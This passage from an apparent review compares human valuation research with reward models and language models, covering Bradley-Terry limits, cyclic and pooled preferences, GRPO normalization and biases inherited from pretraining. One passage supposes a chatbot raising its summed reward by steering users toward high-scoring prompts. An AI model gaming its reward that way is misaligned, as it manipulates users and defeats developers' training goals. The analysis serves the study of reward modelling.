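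A neural network predicted the ratings about as well. It could already recognize objects in photographs, and the researchers trained it further on people's ratings of art, much as developers turn a language model into a reward model. The training did not specify which features to use, but the researchers could decode simple features best from the network's early layers and abstract ones best from its deeper layers. The brain showed a similar progression, with simple features more prominent in early visual areas and abstract ones more prominent in later areas. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people liked a painting.

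Since the weighted sum and the network performed about equally well, accurate predictions on new paintings don't show which computation produced the ratings. They also don't show that people care about the features themselves. Someone who likes seascapes may look like someone who likes blue until they rate a blue painting of something else.

### Imagining the outcome

In simulation, a person imagines what an option would be like and values the imagined experience. In *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013) studied choices between a treat now, such as a glass of wine, and a better one after a month or more. They showed pictures of some options and described others only in words, so that people had to imagine them.

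In a pilot study, 15 people gave higher ratings to options they had imagined in more detail. They were also more willing to wait for such an option when the immediate alternative came with a picture. In a scanner, 20 other people showed more activity in the hippocampus when they chose a delayed option described in words over an immediate one shown in a picture. This difference did not appear when both options had pictures or when neither did, so it wasn't just a response to waiting.

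Lebreton and colleagues interpret this to mean that imagining an option in more detail makes people value it more. But people may also imagine an option in more detail because they already like it, and participants reported the number of details only after they had chosen. The changes in the tea-jelly experiment also fit simulation, since participants apparently formed a lasting representation of a food just by imagining it. Nothing in that process would have corrected them if they had imagined the taste wrongly.

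### Where each method fails

Adding up features fails when the effect of one feature depends on another, as with amount and probability. One drop of juice at a 10% chance is worth 0.1 drops on average, four drops at 10% are worth 0.4, and one drop at 90% is worth 0.9. A monkey that knew these three options and added the gains would value four drops at 90% at 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8, or 1.2 drops, but the true average is 3.6. A chooser who multiplies the features, or adds their logarithms, gets this right.

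Other interactions have no such simple fix. Suppose someone gives a plain cracker 4 out of 10, one with jam 7, and one with smoked fish 6. Jam adds 3 and fish adds 2, so a weighted sum predicts 9 for a cracker with both, though the person might hate it and give it 1. Writing $s$ for jam and $f$ for fish, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not, a fuller formula is:

$$V = 4 + 3s + 2f + c\,sf$$

The right value of $c$ is −8, but the three familiar crackers fit this formula perfectly for any $c$ because none of them has both toppings, so more data on those crackers wouldn't help us find it. Suzuki and colleagues leave open whether the value of food depends on combinations of nutrients in this way. Accurate predictions for left-out items don't rule this out if those items resemble the rest.

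Two good things can be valued less together than the better one alone, which is called the "less-is-more" effect. *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* reports that when macaques performed a task based on this effect, activity in their vmPFC followed the subjective value of each option, whether single or compound, rather than the amount of reward.

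Combining memories can work better than a weighted sum if the person has met something similar, such as another sweet and salty dish. Without such a memory, it has the same problem as in the crackers example. Participants in the tea-jelly experiment liked all the ingredients, but that did not determine how much they would like the mixtures. Combining memories also depends on how the brain stored each ingredient's value. If a person learned that value relative to poor alternatives, their estimate of every new dish made with the ingredient could contain the same error people make when they compare symbols from different groups.

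Simulation can in principle account for how the parts of an option interact, because a person who knows how jam and fish taste may be able to imagine how they would clash. It fails when the person is wrong about how the outcome would unfold, and it may favour outcomes that are easy to picture.

Annotators who judge a chatbot's responses can tell from reading a response whether it is clear or tedious. But they rarely follow a recipe or act on legal advice before marking the better answer, so they must judge its consequences from similar advice they remember, from features such as orderly steps, or by imagining the result. If Lebreton and colleagues are right about imagination, annotators could prefer a response that describes its outcome vividly even when following it would turn out no better than following the alternative.

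## What a single learned score can express

Annotators may compare two responses one attribute at a time, or judge them against others they have recently read. A standard reward model has to predict their choices from one number per response. More data cannot remove the limits of this design, although single scores can accurately predict some choices that look context-dependent.

### One response at a time

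If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response, the score is $r(x, y)$. The other responses on offer do not appear in this function, so they cannot affect the score. To predict choices from larger sets, researchers usually extend the Bradley-Terry model by making the chance of choosing each response proportional to the exponential of its score. For any set $S$ that contains responses A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{e^{r_A}/\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}{e^{r_B}/\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}} = e^{r_A - r_B}$$

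The sums cancel, so the ratio doesn't depend on the other options in the set. The table applies this to the earlier options worth 55, 50 and either 18 or 40 points, with one unit of score for every ten points.

| Third option | Chooses first | Chooses second | Chooses third | First over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 61.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 62.2% |
| 40 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 62.2% |

A better third option takes choices from the other two in proportion to how often each was chosen, so absolute accuracy falls and relative accuracy stays the same. Gluth and colleagues found roughly this pattern with gambles. A reward model of this kind cannot produce a distractor effect in either direction.

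A single learned score can, however, reproduce the effect of divisive normalization on choices between two options. If a model gives each option a fixed score equal to half the natural logarithm of its value, the gap is 0.203 between options worth 15 and 10, and 0.048 between options worth 55 and 50. The pure ratio form gave 0.200 and 0.048. The match is close because the ratio $(A-B)/(A+B)$ depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Researchers therefore cannot tell from pairwise comparisons whether annotators divide by the total on offer or have values that flatten out as quality rises. They need choices that involve a third option.

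The score can also depend on the prompt. A long answer may score well if the user asked for detail and badly if they asked for one line. The prompt includes earlier turns of the conversation, so the score of a second draft could depend on how good the first one was. But the score can't depend on what an annotator read in other conversations, because that text is not in the input.

### Scores for different prompts

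Suppose a reward model gives two answers about poaching eggs scores of 3 and 2, and two poems scores of 1 and 0. Another model gives the answers the same scores but the poems 6 and 5. Both predict that people will pick the better response of each pair 73% of the time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general result. If $c(x)$ is any quantity that depends only on the prompt, adding it to every score changes nothing:

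$$[r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot determine $c(x)$. A trained network still gives definite scores for eggs and poems, but their relative level comes from the language model it started as and from how training on one prompt happens to affect others, not from the annotators.

This does no harm when the developer only compares responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling picks the same winner whatever the constant is. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also has the same ideal result:

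$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the trained chatbot gives response $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels.

The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose a company sends any answer that scores below 2.5 to a human reviewer. It would send both poems for review if it used the first model in the example, and neither if it used the second. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses as training data would keep the cooking answers with one model and the poems with the other. The constant can also matter in long conversations, where a chatbot's reply influences the user's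 next message. If the chatbot's reward is the sum of its scores over all turns, it can increase that reward by steering the user towards prompts with a high constant.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a worked example in which the order reverses. A manager can keep or replace an engine that has low or high mileage. Rawat recovers the rewards using the reasoning behind direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward is implicit in how much training raises or lowers the probability of each option.

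| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

In both columns, keeping the engine beats replacing it by 1.5 at low mileage and by 0.7 at high mileage, so the recovered rewards lead to the right decision at both mileages. But they make keeping a high-mileage engine look slightly better than keeping a low-mileage one, when it is much worse.

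People make similar errors when comparing symbols from separate groups, but they have seen what each symbol paid and don't use all of that information. A reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts never receives such information. People's errors also tend to favour options that were the best in their own group, whereas a Bradley-Terry model's errors across prompts could go in any direction.

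*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes an alternative that could make the errors more alike. The method trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing the classifier the other response. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt has as many wins as losses, so a score of zero means roughly "average for this prompt". An excellent answer compared only with other excellent answers would score about zero, while a mediocre one compared with bad answers would score well.

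The same paper argues for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. These comparisons would provide information about the missing constants, though the paper recommends them to improve annotation quality. A chatbot's responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. In the paper's example, the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve and annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the variance of quality raises this to 72.5%. Comparing across prompts would have the same effect if average quality varied as much between prompts as quality varies among responses to one prompt.

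The argument assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on how much two responses differ in value, even when one is about eggs and the other is a poem. That requires annotators to have something like a common currency for unlike responses. If Walasek and Brown are right that no common currency exists, labels comparing such responses would partly reflect whichever standard came to mind.

### Preferences that go in a circle

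A single score also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because $r_A$ would have to be higher than itself. Any ranking of the three gets at most two of these preferences right. Training captures none of them if the three pairs are equally common, because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The total loss is then 2.08, whereas scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give 2.75, because the confident mistake about C and A adds more loss than the two correct predictions remove.

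*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a "general preference model" that replaces the score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response is a point $(a, b)$ on a plane, and the preference for response $i$ over response $j$ is a logistic function of:

$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, this is $a_i - a_j$ and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. But three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 each beat the next by 0.87, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The full model uses several such planes and weights them according to the prompt.

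The paper tests this on four sets of preference cycles constructed from a dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The general model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models were right 50% to 63% of the time. Because the cycles were artificial and the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, the result shows what each model can represent but not how often human preferences are circular.

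On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model averaged 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9% when both started from a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Chatbots trained with the general model usually won more comparisons against a reference chatbot, but they also wrote longer responses. In the final round of training with the paper's own algorithm and the smaller reward models, the chatbot trained with the general model had a win rate of 48%, compared with 44% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry. After correcting for response length, the rates were 38% and 42%.

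The general model allows cycles, but its preference between A and B still depends only on those two responses. A third response can affect training, because the paper's algorithm scores each response by its average advantage over a group of sampled responses. With only A and B from the circle in the group, A's average is 0.87 higher than B's. Adding C makes all three averages zero, because each response now beats one of the others and loses to the other. This effect comes from the circular preference and involves no rescaling of values.

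If preferences are circular, there may be no best response for a chatbot to learn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes one solution, Nash learning, which treats training as a game between two chatbots. The goal is a chatbot that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, that chatbot would give each response a third of the time.

### Raters who disagree

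Cycles can appear in pooled data even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Disagreement can also distort scores even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and a model trained only on comparisons of those two would correctly predict 60%. If the training data also includes equally many comparisons of A with C and of B with C, B has more wins overall than A, because B always beats C while A beats C only 60% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then put B ahead of A and predict that 58% of people will prefer B.

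Adding C changed nobody's preference between A and B, but it reversed the order of their scores. The finished model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives when it scores a response, but the scores it learned can still depend on which alternatives were in the training data. Developers may not realise that they are choosing a voting rule when they pool labels this way. Rawat points out that they are, and that the rule often resembles the Borda count, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat across all ballots.

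Rawat also describes a 2024 theorem by Ge's group about rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. For a broad class of training losses, including Bradley-Terry, the fitted reward can rank two responses in the opposite order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. Most reward models learn their own features, which gives them more freedom, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

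More comparisons might not reveal the disagreement. If half the annotators rank responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify the different types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. In this example, asking annotators to pick their favourite of the three would be enough, because the divided group would never pick B and an indifferent group would pick it a third of the time.

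Developers can instead train a separate model for each user or group, or train the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Rawat discusses these options. Both methods make the voting rule explicit, but someone still has to choose it.

### Choosing from more than two responses

Asking annotators to choose from larger sets creates its own problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, a model that obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives gives "dog" and "cat" half the choices each. When "feline" is added, the model gives each word a third. But "feline" means the same as "cat", so it should take choices only from "cat", and "dog" should keep its half.

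The error can make a reward model score the less popular type of response higher when the more popular type has more copies. Suppose 60% of people prefer one type and 40% prefer another, and each set contains two responses of the popular type and one of the other. If the 60% split evenly between their two, the three responses are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The model can match these figures only by scoring the less popular type higher by $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29. With one response of each type, the choices would be 60% and 40%, and the model would learn the correct order.

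Xu and colleagues tested this with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to favour an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When it was trained instead on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, although the simulated annotators still chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time.

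The reversal happens because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the concise answer gets the other 30%. A model fitted to those shares predicts that 56% of people would prefer the concise answer in a direct comparison with one informative answer, when the true figure is 30%.

The paper suggests that turning each choice into several pairs might be more robust. In this example, that would not help if the chosen answer simply counts as beating each of the other three. Out of 100 choices, the concise answer wins 30 and gets 90 victories over informative answers, while the informative answers win 70 and get only 70 victories over the concise one. The concise answer again comes out ahead, with 56% of these victories. Asking for a full ranking would solve the problem if people who want an informative answer rank all three above the concise one. The informative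 answers would then get 210 victories to 90, which is the correct 70%.

Ordinary reward models largely avoid this problem because their annotators see only two responses. But with larger sets, the problem can get worse as the chatbot improves. If 80% of a chatbot's responses are the type that 60% of people prefer, sets of four usually contain several nearly identical responses of that type. The paper proves for a simplified model that, with enough data, training would then push the chatbot towards producing only the type that the minority prefers.

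This violation of independence comes from pooling simulated annotators who disagree and offering them near-duplicate answers, not from the brain's normalization. Each annotator has a stable preference for one kind of answer. The counting of wins that Walasek and Brown describe also violates independence without rescaling values.

### Several objectives and side-by-side judges

A single score also fixes how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Suppose answer A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 3 for both. A wins 13 to 12 if accuracy counts three times as much as warmth, but B wins 6 to 5 if they count equally. A reward model that outputs only the total doesn't show the weighting, and changing it means retraining the model.

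Multi-objective reward models output a separate score for each quality, and the developer or the prompt sets the weights afterwards. This makes the trade-off visible and easy to adjust. But adding the weighted scores together gives each response a single number, so for any given prompt, preferences can't form a cycle and a third response can't change which of two others is preferred. To produce either effect, the model would need weights that depend on which responses it is comparing.

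A judge model that takes both responses as input has no such restriction. It can compare them one attribute at a time, as Perkins and Rich's monkeys seemed to do, and it can give accuracy more weight when one response contains a serious mistake. Its preferences can form cycles, but because it reads only two responses, its preference between them can't depend on a third.

This flexibility requires more computation. A judge needs 435 comparisons to cover every pair among 30 responses, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only 30 scores. The judge's result can also depend on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes the asymmetry but doubles the computation.

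### Normalizing rewards during training

Some training algorithms make rewards relative after the reward model has produced them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the chatbot writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

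$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, determines how strongly training makes response $i$ more or less likely. The table applies the formula to three responses with rewards of 55, 50 and either 18 or 40.

| Third reward | Mean | Standard deviation | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 41.0 | 16.4 | 0.854 | 0.549 | 0.305 |
| 40 | 48.3 | 6.2 | 1.069 | 0.267 | 0.802 |

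A better third response widens the gap between the other two from 0.31 to 0.80. Range normalization also widens it, while divisive normalization narrows it. The match with range normalization is only approximate, because the standard deviation also depends on responses between the best and the worst.

This rescaling happens outside the reward model and changes only the strength of the chatbot's training signal. If the reward model scores the same responses again, it will still give the first two 55 and 50, whatever score the third gets. In the human experiments, by contrast, people seemed to remember the relative values and carried them into later choices.

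Subtracting the mean also removes the unknown constant for each prompt, since the constant shifts every reward in the group and the mean by the same amount. But dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the rewards are. In a group of two responses with different rewards, the higher-scoring one always gets +1 and the other −1, whether they differ by 20 points or by a hundredth of a point. When responses are almost equally good, small errors in the reward model can therefore produce as strong a training signal as a large difference in quality would.

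Partly for this reason, some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the first response then scores 5 points above the second whether the third is worth 18 or 40.

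## Human-like value effects in reward models and language models

A standard reward model scores each response on its own, so it cannot show a distractor effect. Its scores could still resemble human judgments in other ways, such as shifting with the wording of a question or favouring whatever is familiar. Researchers have found several effects like these in reward models and in the language models underlying them, but the causes are hard to identify.

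### Scoring a whole vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. All ten were built on language models from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which a language model processes text, and include whole words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of code. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. Scoring every token finds the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which a sample of ordinary responses would probably miss.

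Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based one gave its top score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based one to "freedom". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so training lowered the scores of the words themselves and made them a surface proxy for harm.

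The researchers then compared the scores with two lists in which experts had coded the emotional tone of words. More positive words scored higher as answers to "greatest", as they should. In eight of the ten models, the scores also rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. The same was true of nine models when the question asked for the "best thing ever". When it asked for the "worst thing ever", five of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among negative words.

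Christian and colleagues liken this to a framing effect in people. In their example, one holiday has many attractions and many drawbacks, and another has few of either. People tend to pick the first holiday whether they are asked which they would prefer or which they would cancel.

The resemblance is fairly loose. The people in the holiday example contradict themselves, because they both prefer and reject the same option. But a reward model that scores "murder" low as the best thing and high as the worst thing is just correctly scoring the same answer to two different questions. Scores also vary more among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones, and this finding does need explaining.

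The shape of the score distributions may be enough to explain why the models are more sensitive to positive words under "best" and to negative words under "worst". For all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a small number scored much higher. A model that distinguishes finely between good answers but gives bad ones similar scores will have this difference in sensitivity. Annotators rarely have to choose between two absurd answers, so their comparisons do little to train a reward model to tell such answers apart.

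### Common words and human rankings

Reward models also tended to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so a second analysis controlled for emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
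| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. Under "best", the control removed the effect in most models, which means much of the effect came from the popularity of positive words. Under "worst", the effect became stronger with the control.

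Reward models may favor common words because they start as language models, which is a simpler explanation than mere exposure. A language model learns to give common words a higher probability because they are more likely to come next. Some of that preference may remain after the developer retrains the network to output scores, as Christian and colleagues themselves suggest. Frequency would then be an unusual surface proxy, because the model could have acquired it before seeing any human comparisons.

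The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 items, from "Gravity" to "Sliced bread". The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, with a range of 0.22 to 0.39. The average between two reward models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the website's users would agree on about 65% of pairs, and two reward models would agree on about 78%.

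The website's users ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th on average, probably because training to avoid harmful responses lowers the score of sexual words in any context.

These figures don't measure how well the models score a chatbot's responses, which is their normal use. The website's users are not a representative sample, they see pictures, and the site's question doesn't mention greatness. But the reward models' scores agreed with each other much more than with people's judgments, so the models must share something that these human judgments lack. The shared factor could be similar training comparisons or the language models they started from.

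### Values inherited from the language model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests how the starting model influences a reward model. It uses a psychological word list that distinguishes agency, which covers individual goals (e.g. "success"), from communion, which covers relationships (e.g. "love"). The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative.

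Under positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Under negative questions, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized, and both groups still had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

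The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves assigned to these words as the next word after the question. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

They also compared the two language models over their whole shared vocabulary. By the same reasoning as in direct preference optimization, the difference between any two language models amounts to an implicit reward that would turn one into the other. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the researchers' score for the token is:

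$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

The score multiplies the difference between the logarithms, which is the implicit reward, by the average probability, which keeps very rare tokens from dominating. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50%, the logarithms differ by 1.61, and the score is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. A nonsense token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger difference, 6.9, but a score of only about 0.000003.

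When the researchers applied this to small versions of both models, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

Christian and colleagues also tested whether human comparisons could remove the difference. They trained new reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, larger amounts shrank the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove it.

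Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between either of these models and one built from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had added a training objective that preserves the language model's ability to write text, and this may also have preserved its biases, so the pair doesn't show that ordinary training would need as much data to close the gap.

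One-word answers to vague questions are unlike most responses annotators compare. They are close to novel options for a reward model, and the language model it started from may influence its scores most there. But a chatbot in training also produces responses unlike those the annotators saw. The experiment shows that two networks can learn from the same human choices and still generalize differently to new cases. Any resemblance between a reward model's scores and human valuation may therefore depend on the language model it started from.

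### Relative value in language models

Language models can do the learning experiments that revealed relative values in people. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave a language model four pairs of slot machines. Their average payoffs were the same numbers as for Touchard and Hayes's symbols, from $15 and $18 in the lowest pair to $33 and $36 in the highest. The model chose between the machines in each pair five times and received the results of both. It then chose between all 28 possible pairs without feedback. A language model doesn't remember earlier prompts, so each prompt included a full record of past payoffs.

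The researchers tested four models and further analysed only the two that learned the original pairs best, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 Turbo showed a strong relative value bias. It picked the $21 machine over the $18 one in 17% of runs, compared with 39% for Touchard and Hayes's students, apparently because the $21 machine had been the worse of its pair. Llama-2-70B's choices were noisier, and its bias was not statistically significant.

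Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo picked the more valuable machine in two of the choices.

| Prompt | $21 over $18 | $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 90% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 30% | 100% |
| Estimate expected winnings first | 97% | 100% |
| Record states how much more or less each machine paid than its partner | 3% | 63% |

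Estimating the winnings removed the bias in both models, though it had only reduced the bias in people in an earlier experiment. Stating the comparisons made the bias strong in both models. Llama-2-70B then picked the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. In another version, the researchers listed each payoff on its own line without numbering the rounds, so the record no longer showed which machines had appeared together. This nearly eliminated the bias in GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference to Llama-2-70B.

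The usual explanation for relative values in people is efficient coding, which concerns the limited firing range of neurons. GPT-4 Turbo had every payoff in its prompt, and when it had to estimate absolute values first, it used them almost perfectly. Its errors came from how it used the record of payoffs, partly because of the record's layout.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) extended the test to five tasks and four models, with 1,200 runs in total. Stating the comparisons between outcomes in the prompt raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the final test from 77% to 73%. People show a similar trade-off. The bias was significant in two of the five tasks with the standard prompt and in four with the comparisons.

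In both cases, the exception most relevant to the human evidence was Bavard and Palminteri's task with sets of two and three options. The test had little power in that task because a perfect chooser would pick the option with the higher relative value 97% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a bias to show.

To describe the bias, the researchers fitted a learning rule that mixes two versions of each payoff:

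$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff's position in the range of all payoffs so far, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its position in the range of the current round, so both are range-normalized. The weight $\omega$ averaged 0.13 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons.

Even a small weight on relative position can reverse a choice. If all payoffs run from $15 to $36, $21 has an absolute position of 0.29 and $18 has 0.14. Suppose the $21 payoff was the lowest in its round and the $18 payoff was the highest in its round, so their relative positions are 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.13, their values are 0.249 and 0.254, so the machine that paid less has a slightly higher value. With a weight of 0.26, the values are 0.21 and 0.37.

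In addition to using relative coding, the fitted models learned more from results that confirmed a choice than from results that contradicted it. A learning rule with this asymmetry but no relative values reproduced part of the bias, because it tends to repeat earlier choices. Wagner and colleagues' account of repetition raises the possibility that repeating choices also contributes to the bias in people.

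All four of these models had been further trained for chat, which often involves human feedback. To see whether that training caused the bias, Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, which had been trained only to predict text. When the prompt included the comparisons, it chose the option with the higher relative value 91% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a perfect chooser. With the standard prompt it did so 61% of the time, no more often than a perfect chooser. The bias therefore does not require human feedback, but in this model it may depend on the prompt's wording.

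The researchers also examined the 3,072 units in Gemma-7B's final hidden layer. With the standard prompt, the difference in relative value between two options predicted the activity of 3% of the units, and the difference in absolute value predicted 19%. With the prompt that stated the comparisons in words, the figures were 72% and 2%. The model's internal activity therefore changed along with its choices. But the units may reflect the prompt's description of each machine instead of a comparison the network made itself.

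These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 open and commercial models, including frontier ones, for a different kind of context effect. It starts from a theory that cues such as place and time remind people of similar past choices, and that these memories affect how much weight people give each feature of their options. For example, someone might care less about price at an airport than in a supermarket.

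Cues strongly affected the choices of all 12 models, in the same direction as in people, but only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the predicted change in feature weights. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased sensitivity, which counts against the idea that such effects come from limited computing capacity. The context effects fit the theory's first step, in which people match a problem to a category of similar past choices, but the models' behaviour did not fit the whole proposed process.

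### Value signals inside language models

Some researchers have looked inside language models for direct counterparts of the brain's value signals. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) describe "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", where a neuron is one number in the network's internal state. They trained a small network, or probe, to read the internal state at the start of a problem and predict whether the language model would solve it. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. These few are the value neurons.

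"Value" here means expected future reward, as in reinforcement learning, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In people, the nearest equivalent would be confidence in an answer rather than how much they want a snack. The predictions were also only modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, they ranked a question the model went on to answer correctly above one it got wrong 67% of the time on average. Ranking the questions by length alone did so 62% of the time.

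The dopamine neurons take their name from cells in the brain that signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected. In the language model, they predict how much each paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success. If $V$ is that chance and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, the change at paragraph $t$ is:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V_t - V_{t-1}$$

With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), a paragraph that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 has a change of +0.5. The researchers estimated the chances by having the model finish the problem many times from each point, and kept only changes larger than 0.3. They used the neurons to choose among four possible next paragraphs at each step. Accuracy on math problems averaged 72% across three models, compared with 66% for choosing at random.

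Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou also silenced the top 1% of value neurons, one layer at a time, by setting them to zero. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 75% to an average of 20% across the four layers tested, while silencing random neurons hardly changed it. They also tested factual questions in one of these layers and found little change. They describe this evidence as preliminary. The chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and silencing such neurons could disrupt reasoning whether or not they carry information about reward.

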